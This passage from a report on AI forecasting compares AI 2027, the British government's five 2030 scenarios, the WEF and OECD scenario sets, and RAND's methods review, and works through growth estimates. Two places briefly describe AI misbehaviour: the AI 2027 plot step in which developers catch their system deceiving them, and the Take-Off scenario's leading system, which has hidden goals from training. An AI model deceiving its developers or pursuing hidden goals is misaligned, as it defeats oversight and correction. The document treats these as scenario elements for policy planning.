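| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because the update relies heavily on data from one company. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Another weakness is that the earliest date uses only the few simulations in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave that less than a 4 percent chance. The earliest date therefore relies on the model in the region where it has just failed, and the authors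 have not yet worked out why it failed.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The update is good evidence that AI research is speeding up and that 2027 is a serious possibility, but much weaker evidence that such a system will probably be developed that year.

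### AI as a normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with nearly the opposite outlook. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they think people and institutions will shape its effects on society, as they did with those inventions, and that treating AI as a separate, superintelligent species is a mistake.

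The central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that AI brings benefits and does harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many steps lie between development and deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects the large effects to take decades.

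They use Kokotajlo's own record as evidence. They write that his 2021 essay was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, even about the direction of change. He conceded this in a discussion with one of them. The grading of *AI 2027* shows a milder version of the same pattern.

By November 2026 the position had shifted somewhat. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI finds new drugs faster but clinical trials hold them up, they want to ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They are founding a research organisation to work on such bottlenecks, so they have a professional interest in the subject,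 much as the AI Futures Project has in short timelines.

They still doubt that automated research is close. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This doesn't contradict METR, because AI can double a laboratory's pace by running experiments quickly while people still choose which ones to run. The superhuman researcher in *AI 2027*, however, also has to choose the experiments.

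The AI Futures Project makes concessions too. Lifland lengthens his forecasts because a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress, and Halstead allows for research steps that must happen in sequence, however many AI systems there are. The group also wants governments to slow development, which makes sense only if institutions can affect the outcome.

The two sides disagree most about how much needs to happen outside the AI companies. Most of *AI 2027* takes place inside one firm, which builds and uses the technology and needs no licence to do so. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest there, so they are a poor reason to doubt that AI could automate AI research by 2028. They matter much more later in the story, when robots fill new factories within a couple of years. *AI 2027* assumes, without a trend to support it, that superintelligent planning and government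 backing overcome delays in construction, supply and law. A forecaster writing an outlook for 2030 could therefore accept the story's account of AI research and still reject its account of the economy.

### What detail does to probability

Writing a story means deciding things that a survey can leave open. Because *AI 2027* gives months and amounts, titotal could find the assumption that determined its dates, and anyone can look up whether OpenAI's revenue reached $18 billion. But each event added to a story makes the whole story less likely to happen.

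Take five steps from the plot, with invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened: AI automates coding by the end of 2027 (50 percent), superintelligence follows within a year (50 percent), China steals a leading model (60 percent), the developers catch their system deceiving them (50 percent), and the decision falls to a small committee (50 percent). The chance of all five is

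0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375,

or less than 4 percent, although no single step is unlikely. The real story contains dozens of steps. Both endings depend on the same events up to the committee's decision, so together they can't be more likely than those events are.

Added detail tends to make a story feel more likely to readers, because each detail gives a reason for the next. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and another judged the probability of a break alone. The first group gave a higher probability, even though a break could happen for many other reasons.

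A story's low overall probability is a poor reason to dismiss the individual events in it. In the example, the first two steps together have a 25 percent chance, which is the number someone preparing for superintelligence should plan around. *AI 2027* is already false as written because China did not merge its AI companies on schedule, but this hardly affects the chance that AI will automate coding by 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have prevented some of the confusion by printing a probability beside each major event.

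Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in the summer of 2026 and uses detail to recommend a path rather than predict one. According to *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the scenario describes an international deal in which countries pause the training of the most powerful models, open AI research to foreign inspection, and build data centres and chip factories so that others can quickly disable them if someone breaks the agreement. The column doubts that governments are willing even to discuss such a deal, which would make the plan unlikely. An unlikely plan can still be worth having, and the detail lets critics look for the step at which it would fail.

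## The British government's five scenarios for 2030

*AI 2027* follows one path and splits it only near the end. Government planners usually want several quite different paths so they can check whether a policy would work in each, a method they call scenario planning. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five such paths as a shared starting point for all departments. It gives no probabilities, which limits what planners can do with the scenarios.

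### How GO-Science built the scenarios

The method dates from 2023, when GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for an earlier set of scenarios. It chose five "critical uncertainties", important questions that nobody can yet answer, and described two extreme but plausible answers to each, which gives 32 possible combinations. The team then compared each answer with every answer to the other questions, 40 pairs in all, and removed combinations that made no sense. Each pair appears in eight combinations, so if nobody would rely heavily on unsafe AI, for example, all eight that include both low safety and high use are removed. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

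The 2026 team kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts gave advice or reviewed drafts. The experts included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the economist Diane Coyle, and Anton Korinek, who also co-wrote Anthropic's economic scenarios. After comments from reviewers, GO-Science made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, bringing the total to six. It rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

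| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability ratings correspond to three trajectories. At a rating of 1, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and at 5, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The scale covers what is plausible for 2030, so even a rating of 1 means AI much more capable than that of 2026.

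### The five futures

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, suitable data and better designs. Firms adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted electricity, and it adds little to economic growth. Job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks generally keep up, and competition makes AI cheap.

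**Open Frontier** has equally capable AI, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have almost caught up with the best private ones. AI therefore spreads about as fast as the internet did. Economic growth rises considerably, and technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers. Users can remove the models' safeguards, so attackers generally outpace defenders.

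In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people in charge of most tasks. About half of businesses use AI. Unemployment stays stable, real wages rise, and Britain's allies agree on safety standards.

AI is no more capable in **Transformation Economy**, but two American companies control the leading systems. From 2029, most firms automate many of their remote jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Productivity rises, but British growth falls because the unemployed spend less and the profits go abroad. The AI systems generally do what their operators intend.

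In **Take-Off**, AI automates its own development. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but the economy grows quickly because investment and spending by the wealthy replace the lost demand. An American partnership of companies and government controls the best systems and releases them to the public after a delay of about six months. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical infrastructure.

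Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare because they have the same capability rating but opposite results for workers. Anthropic's scenarios raise capability, use and autonomy together, so they cannot show how results for workers might differ at the same level of capability.

The economic descriptions are much vaguer than Anthropic's. GO-Science puts growth at "early-2000s" rates in Augmented Growth and at the level of the "post-war boom" in Take-Off. Britain grew by roughly 2.5 to 3 percent a year in both periods, so these descriptions don't distinguish the two scenarios' growth rates in 2030. GO-Science gives few figures, but it does say that the economy in Augmented Growth could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, which is about 2.9 percent a year.

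### Testing a retraining programme

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they test a policy against all five scenarios. They can also add a shock, such as the failure of a safety rule that everyone had relied on. The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that departments can add their own and see what changes.

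A hypothetical programme gives displaced office workers six months of paid training, with half of the places in AI skills and half in jobs such as care and construction.

| Scenario | What happens to displaced workers | How the programme does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | There are few of them, and many accept large pay cuts | A small programme is enough, and few AI jobs await its graduates |
| Open Frontier | Most find work, often at much lower pay | Many people apply, but well-paid AI jobs are scarce |
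| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs appear in AI companies and in overseeing AI | The AI courses work well |
| Transformation Economy | Half find work, mostly in jobs that need manual skill or human contact | The AI courses largely fail, and tax revenue falls just as applications rise |
| Take-Off | Half find work, and most people can add little through office work | The AI courses fail, but a growing economy could pay for income support |

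The fixed split is the programme's main weakness. A better version would start small and move places from AI skills to care and construction if entry-level hiring collapsed. The test also shows a benefit of wage insurance that planning for a single future could miss. Displaced workers take pay cuts in four of the five scenarios, so insurance that tops up their pay in a new job would help in all of those. In the fifth, Augmented Growth, few people would claim it, so it would cost little.

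The answer is less clear for 2040. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, GO-Science considers it increasingly likely that machines will take over physical work on a large scale by then. Someone who retrained as a builder in 2029 might have only a decade of secure work. In Augmented Growth, the customs and laws that protect office jobs may weaken during the 2030s, which would make that scenario more like Transformation Economy.

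### Findings for all five futures

GO-Science lists seven themes that recur in "most or all futures":

- AI becomes more capable.
- It can bring large benefits, such as higher productivity and better public services.
- It can do serious harm if governments don't act, even without dramatic progress.
- Office work changes, including where few people lose their jobs.
- A few companies dominate the most advanced AI.
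- Adoption grows, but unevenly.
- Countries continue to compete over AI.

The claim about dominant companies fails in Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The first theme holds in all five scenarios only because GO-Science wrote none in which progress stops. A finding that appears in every scenario is therefore only as reliable as the choice of scenarios. The claim about office work has better support because it holds even in Slow Burn, where many office workers spend the day managing several AI agents and checking their output.

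### What changed since the first set

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, but the office published it in April 2025. An annex to the new edition compares the two sets of scenarios.

| First set | 2026 set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI improves more, but adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more about benefits |
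| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – |
| – | Augmented Growth | New |

The biggest change is in the scenario with the least AI progress. In AI Disappoints, AI had improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big development. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint so clearly. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering.

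The ratings don't show this change because the scale changed too. Open Frontier has a lower capability rating than its predecessor because it now represents a slowdown, not because its AI is weaker than the AI of 2023. Plotting both sets of ratings on one chart would wrongly suggest that GO-Science had become less impressed by AI.

Some of the changes correct earlier mistakes instead of responding to events. The first set combined widespread automation with a middling adoption rating of 3, and GO-Science raised the rating because mass job losses would require many more firms to use AI. The new edition also contains an error, since the annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access and the main text gives it a 3.

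Augmented Growth is a largely favourable future, a kind GO-Science deliberately left out of its first set of scenarios because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need government action. Leaving it out kept attention on problems, but gave departments no picture of success to compare their plans with.

### Two other sets of scenarios

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) bases its scenarios on only two questions: whether AI advances exponentially or incrementally, and whether AI skills are widespread or limited among workers.

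| | Widespread skills | Limited skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

Four boxes are easy to remember, but this design cannot test the retraining programme because workers' skills are one of its two axes. Moving from the right column to the left already assumes that training has worked. The Forum's own story suggests that even successful training would not be enough. In Supercharged Progress, world growth approaches double digits and workers are well prepared, yet wages plummet in most sectors.

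The World Economic Forum uses arrows, which it calls illustrative, to show the direction of eight indicators, such as unemployment and productivity growth. It also recommends "no-regret" moves for businesses, including "Start small, build fast, scale what works". Advice this general can hardly fail in any future, so the fact that it works in all four scenarios is little evidence of its value.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only what AI can do. It describes four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics. It also includes variants with uneven progress, such as a "Forgetful AI" that reasons well but learns little on the job. The last three trajectories closely resemble the British ones, but Hobbs also advised on the British scenarios,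 so the two sources are not independent.

Unlike GO-Science, Hobbs and colleagues attach a measurable marker to each trajectory. For software, they use the time horizon at 50 percent success in mid-2030, which is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. These figures fit the paper's doubling times only if a day means 24 hours of work, so "2 days" is about 48 hours of work, or six ordinary working days.

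Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month the paper appeared, already exceeded the lowest marker of 4 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Going from 12 hours to 48 takes two doublings, which would finish in October 2026 at four months each or in April 2027 at seven. Software could therefore reach the "slow" level for 2030 about three years early, although progress could still stop there.

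The higher markers may be hard to check. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The British scenarios are even harder to narrow down early, because their slowdowns begin only after 2028 and their mass layoffs only in 2029, so rapid progress in 2026 and 2027 would fit all five.

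### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

GO-Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty when even the range of outcomes is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues also give no likelihoods, partly because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

Giving a probability to a whole scenario would be falsely precise. Six ratings with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, so any exact combination is very unlikely. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, and a 20 percent probability for "Open Frontier" means nothing until someone decides which mixtures count as that scenario. The scenarios also leave out British policy, so a probability would describe a country whose government does nothing new about mass unemployment.

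Assigning probabilities to scenarios can also lead planners to ignore the less likely ones. If GO-Science gave Augmented Growth 40 percent and each of the others 15, some departments would prepare for Augmented Growth alone, even though the other four would have a combined probability of 60 percent. Low probabilities can also mislead planners, as the superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for olympiad gold would have done.

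But readers will weight the scenarios even if the report doesn't, and the easiest way is to treat them all as equally likely. The probability of very fast AI progress then depends on the share of scenarios that describe it, which is 20 percent in the British set (one of five), 25 percent in the OECD's and 50 percent in the World Economic Forum's. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave a 14 percent probability to that study's own version of rapid progress.

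Some users even drop scenarios. Britain's health department kept only the three with high capability, reasoning that it needed to work out how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may be sensible, but it effectively gives slow progress no weight without anyone having to defend a figure. The economists in the same survey gave slow progress a 39 percent chance.

Without probabilities, nobody can score the authors' judgement either. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a story in which American AI investment stalls around 2026. Investment has grown, but the story was a "what if", so the miss isn't evidence of how well its authors forecast. Similarly, after 2030 someone will be able to find a part of every British scenario that came true, but that won't be evidence of good forecasting.

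In *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook from the appliedAI Institute, experts weigh three projections against new evidence and revise their assessment, but they don't give numerical probabilities. The institute looks only 36 months ahead because it thinks longer projections are too uncertain to be useful for decisions. That horizon suits a company that can change its plans every year, but it is little help in planning a pension system or a power station.

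Spending decisions need at least a rough probability. Suppose that preparing to retrain a million people costs £2 billion now and would save £10 billion if mass displacement came. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of mass displacement is above 20 percent (2 ÷ 10). Two of the five British scenarios involve mass displacement, so weighting all five equally gives a 40 percent chance. That would justify the spending, but a planner who puts the chance at 10 percent should decide against it.

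The best solution is to put probabilities on measurable events and leave the stories without them. As a rough illustration, take the economists' 39, 47 and 14 percent for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and suppose that the chance of British unemployment above 8 percent in 2030 is 2, 20 and 60 percent respectively. The overall chance is

0.39 × 0.02 + 0.47 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.19,

or 19 percent, just short of what the programme needs. Raising the middle figure from 20 to 25 percent lifts the total to 21 percent and reverses the decision. The planner would then know what to study next: why AI of the same capability leaves most people in work in Augmented Growth and puts so many out of work in Transformation Economy. The stories are useful for that, because they describe the laws, customs and business decisions that could lead to either result.

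## What the cases share, and a procedure for producing an outlook

A full outlook needs trend data, economic models and surveys as well as forecasts and scenarios, because no single method covers everything from computing power to AI's effects on society.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Method | Looks ahead to | Links covered | Probabilities | Checks so far | Producer or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
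| Stanford panel, 2016 | Expert discussion | 2030 | Capability, diffusion, social effects | No | Cars too early, language models missed | Stanford University |
| PwC, 2017 | Economic model | 2030 | Diffusion, GDP | No | Nobody can score the headline | PwC |
| Tournament, 2022 | Scored forecasts | 2100 | Mainly capability and risks | Yes | 38 questions | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Trend extrapolation | 2030 | Inputs, capability, GDP | Rarely | Compute on trend, mathematics years too late | Google DeepMind |
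| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity formula | About 2034 | Diffusion, productivity | No | None yet | MIT |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | Economic scenario model | Start of 2030 | Diffusion, GDP, wages, jobs | No | None yet | Anthropic |
| Karger and colleagues, 2026 | Survey with conditional forecasts | 2030 and 2050 | Capability, diffusion, GDP, jobs | Yes | None before 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
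| LEAP, since 2025 | Repeated survey | 2040 and beyond | All five | Yes | Capability forecasts mostly too low | Forecasting Research Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Story built on a timeline model | 2030 | Capability, politics | In the model, not the story | Events at 65–90% of its pace | AI Futures Project |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Scenario planning | 2030 | Capability, diffusion, jobs, politics | No | No scorable forecasts | British government |

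Most of these forecasters expect AI's use to lag behind its abilities. The panels and Epoch AI underestimated capability, at least in mathematics, while *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. Forecasts of politics and public reaction have been less accurate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking growth curves seriously, and that this method fails or misleads when they apply it to politics. If politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops, those records will be a weaker guide to the 2030s.

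Some conflicts between the cases disappear when their numbers are put on the same basis. PwC's 14 percent gain builds up over about 14 years, or one percentage point a year, while the 8.3 percent gain in Anthropic's substantial scenario arrives in three and a half years, or 2.3 points a year. Similarly, a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't strictly contradict a median date of 2050 for AGI, because AI could surpass people at AI research and still be too costly or unreliable for other office work. But anyone who believes both dates should be able to explain the 23-year gap.

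The largest conflict is over economic growth, and it narrows but doesn't disappear when the figures cover the same period. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.3 percent a year, while growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches more than 15 percent. However, the economists' figure is a five-year average, and Anthropic's is the rate in the final year. Over the same five years, growth in the extreme scenario averages roughly 8 percent a year. Both assume similar use of AI in 2030, with the economists assuming 24 percent of working hours and Anthropic 30 percent of all work.

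Two real differences remain. First, AI raises productivity by 13 percent in the extreme scenario, but the economists' answers imply productivity only about 5 percent higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Second, firms in Anthropic's model invest so much that GDP rises more than twice as much as productivity, whereas the economists expect rapid progress to add 1.3 points a year to GDP growth and one point to productivity growth.

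The table also shows that the cases are not fully independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran three of them, so those three share designers and ways of asking questions. AI developers paid for two others.

### What RAND found about the methods

RAND's review of the field focuses on AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues rate common signals by how consistent and independent they are, which is not the same as accuracy. They rate trends in compute and investment "high", the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific AGI dates and economic forecasts "low".

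Sarma and colleagues' main complaint is weak validation. A single person or small team typically builds each influential model, and hardly anyone tries to reproduce the results, whereas climate scientists compare models from many competing groups. For example, in 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford as much computation as the human brain might require, and got a median date for AGI of around 2050. Others have since put newer data into this kind of model and got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, so the choice of estimate can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for independent replications and for "red teams" that try to break the leading forecasts.

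They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. One of their examples is FrontierMath, the benchmark that Epoch AI used in its outlook. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier AGI dates as a real signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. This weakens the agreement between methods as evidence.

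A forecast can change the outcome by attracting money or prompting regulation, so forecasters should state what response they assume. The AI Futures Project, for example, states its assumption that nobody pauses development.

RAND advises officials to ask conditional questions. A minister who hears that there is a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment still doesn't know whether a training programme would reduce that chance, so the minister should ask for one forecast with the programme and one without.

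Sarma and colleagues also recommend clear triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Elsewhere they advise against automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without any single one changing policy dramatically, and because people disagree about what a threshold means once AI reaches it. A sensible compromise is a trigger that requires a review by a set date but leaves the response open. Such a review could come soon, since Claude already led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, although "led" is a looser standard than "automated".

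The right trigger depends on the policy. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security agencies should respond to capability. Help for displaced workers can wait for labour market data, but governments need years to pass the laws and build the payment systems, so they have to start that work before the data arrive.

### A procedure in ten steps

1. Name the decision that the outlook will serve. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people also make forecasts for small talk, attention and reputation, none of which requires accuracy.
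2. Choose outcomes that someone can measure, and give each one a data source and a deadline.
3. Start from base rates and official projections, and find out whether the projections already include an effect from AI.
4. Forecast capability, diffusion and economic effects separately, so that readers can see which of them produces the result.
5. Combine at least two methods, preferably with different data.
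6. Give a range, and state how often the outcome should fall inside it.
7. Ask critics to attack the most important inputs, and publish how far the result moves.
8. Publish the resolution criteria and early indicators in advance. LEAP's question about the Millennium problems shows how much trouble unclear criteria can cause.
9. Disclose who paid, who supplied the data and what the authors could gain.
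10. Update and score the outlook on dates fixed beforehand. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who built a reputation by advertising his more successful forecasts. Fixed dates prevent that.

### Applying it to US growth around 2030

Suppose an American budget office has to decide how much revenue to count on in the early 2030s. It could forecast the average yearly growth of inflation-adjusted GDP over 2029, 2030 and 2031, as measured by the figures the Bureau of Economic Analysis has published by the end of March 2032. Averaging over three years reduces the effect of a single recession or rebound. The office would also need a forecast of wages, because much of the government's revenue comes from taxing them.

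Past growth gives a first idea of the range. The American economy grew by more than 4 percent a year from 1996 to 1998 and hardly at all from 2008 to 2010. Official projections for the late 2020s are about 2 percent a year.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent to slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities. AI has since advanced faster than most panels expected, but the rapid scenario also requires capable robots, for which there is much less evidence. Adjusting the probabilities to 25, 50 and 25 percent is reasonable, though a matter of judgement.

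For diffusion, the share of work done with AI rises by about 1, 4 and 11 percentage points a year in 2028 and 2029 under Anthropic's growth curves. The economists' forecast for rapid progress implies only 3.5 points a year, so the calculation below uses 7 points for the rapid-progress case.

For economic effects, it uses the productivity formula with savings between those in Anthropic's scenarios and those that the economists' answers imply. It then multiplies the productivity gain by 1.3 to allow for extra investment. With moderate progress, AI adds

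4 × 0.45 × 0.60 × 1.3 = 1.4 percentage points a year,

where 0.45 is the saving, stated as a logarithm, and 0.60 is the labour share.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Yearly rise in the share of work done with AI | 1 point | 4 points | 7 points |
| Saving where people use AI (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| AI's addition to growth | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
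| Growth according to the formula | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Growth according to the economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Average of the two | 2.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Weighting the last row by the probabilities gives

0.25 × 2.1 + 0.50 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 4.3 = 3.1 percent.

The two methods overlap because the factor of 1.3 and part of the adoption figure come from the same economists. Their forecasts cover 2025 to 2029, so using them in the table assumes that the economists would say much the same about 2029 to 2031.

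The range has to cover recessions and booms as well as AI. Three-year averages of American growth since 1990 have had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Raising this to 1.2 points for slow and moderate progress and 2 points for rapid progress, to allow for errors in the forecast itself, gives an 80 percent range of 1.2 to 5.2 percent. But under these bell curves, the probability of growth above 10 percent is less than 1 in 1,000, which is too low when a serious economic model can produce such growth. Reserving a 2 percent probability for it raises the top of the range to 5.5 percent.

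The result is a median of about 3 percent, with an 80 percent range from 1.2 to 5.5 percent. The median is higher than the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent and lower than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas suggest. If the office counted on 3 percent growth and got 1.2 percent, the economy of 2031 would be about 5 percent smaller than planned, and revenue would probably fall short by a similar share. The office should know how it would cover that gap before it spends the money.

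Critics could attack three inputs:

| Change | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| AI use spreads half as fast | 2.7% |
| The economists' original probabilities | 2.8% |
| Stronger investment (a factor of 1.67) | 3.3% |

Each change moves the forecast by less than half a point, partly because half of the forecast comes from the survey, which most of these changes do not affect. Ordinary economic swings therefore contribute more to the range than any one of these disputes.

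Critics should also check the savings, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues note that AI slowed down experienced programmers in a METR trial, but the programmers believed that it had made them 20 percent faster.

The best early indicator is the share of work done with AI. Suppose this share is 7 percent in surveys at the end of 2027, and the office considers that result four times as likely under rapid progress as under moderate progress and almost impossible under slow progress. The odds of rapid against moderate progress change from 25:50 to 100:50, which raises the probability of rapid progress to 67 percent and the growth forecast to 3.9 percent. The office could publish this revision in March 2028 and score the original forecast four years later. It should also disclose that some of the adoption figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if AI seems to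 be spreading quickly.

### A 2040 outlook with weights and signposts

This calculation is much less useful for 2040, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then or how many robots there will be. A few broad scenarios work better, if measurable boundaries separate them. The table below gives illustrative probabilities for such scenarios. Every possible size of the American economy falls into exactly one row, so anyone can score the probabilities in 2041.

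| US economy in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Average growth | Probability | Possible cause | Signposts in the early 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Below 1.3% | 10% | War, financial crisis or an AI disaster | AI investment falls for several years |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.3–2.9% | 45% | AI spreads like earlier technologies | AI's share of work levels off, and the labour share is steady |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 2.9–5.1% | 30% | AI does much office work, but physical work limits growth | Productivity grows by over 2.5% a year for five years |
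| Above 2.0 | Above 5.1% | 15% | AI and robots replace most labour | Robot production doubles every year or two, and the labour share falls by a point a year |

The official projections and the economists' overall forecast fall in the row from 1.2 to 1.5. The forecasts for rapid progress, from both economists and AI experts, fall in the row from 1.5 to 2.0. The 15 percent probability of an economy more than twice today's size is a compromise between two views. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, while the Epoch AI researchers described it as the most likely path. Well-informed people could defend 3 percent or 40 percent.

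If a planner would decide differently at 3 percent than at 40 percent, the outlook can't settle the decision. The planner then needs a policy that works reasonably well at either figure.

### Plans that work in many futures

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives from those whose value depends on the date. Staff who can test AI systems, regular monitoring and channels for talking to other governments are useful on almost any timeline. Strict safety rules for the near future make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on it being further away.

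An example with invented costs shows how a plan can avoid depending on a precise probability. A government is considering income support for displaced workers. The costs, in billions of dollars, include spending and the harm to people who get no help.

| Policy | Little displacement | Mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 |
| Pass the law and build the payment system now, expand later | 1 | 12 |
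| Launch the full programme now | 8 | 8 |

If the chance of mass displacement is *p*, waiting costs 30*p* on average and preparing costs 1 + 11*p*. Waiting is cheaper than preparing only if *p* is below about 5 percent, and launching the full programme is cheaper than preparing only if *p* is above 64 percent. A planner who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree to prepare. They would still need to argue about the costs, but these are easier to estimate than *p*.

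Governments can prepare too much for early AGI. Some people argue that they should always plan for it because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too much, but Sarma and colleagues reply that this reasoning, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution. Poorly designed rules can favour large companies or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. On the other hand, many of these preparations would come too late if AGI arrived before 2030.

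### How well AI systems forecast

Following all ten steps for dozens of outcomes would take experts months. AI systems can now do much of the work cheaply. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the startup FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources and estimating a 7 percent chance. A system from another startup, Preseen, estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

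In July 2026 several AI systems roughly matched the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the startup Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The institute had earlier extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026 (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). Good Judgment reports that in LEAP's fifth survey the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

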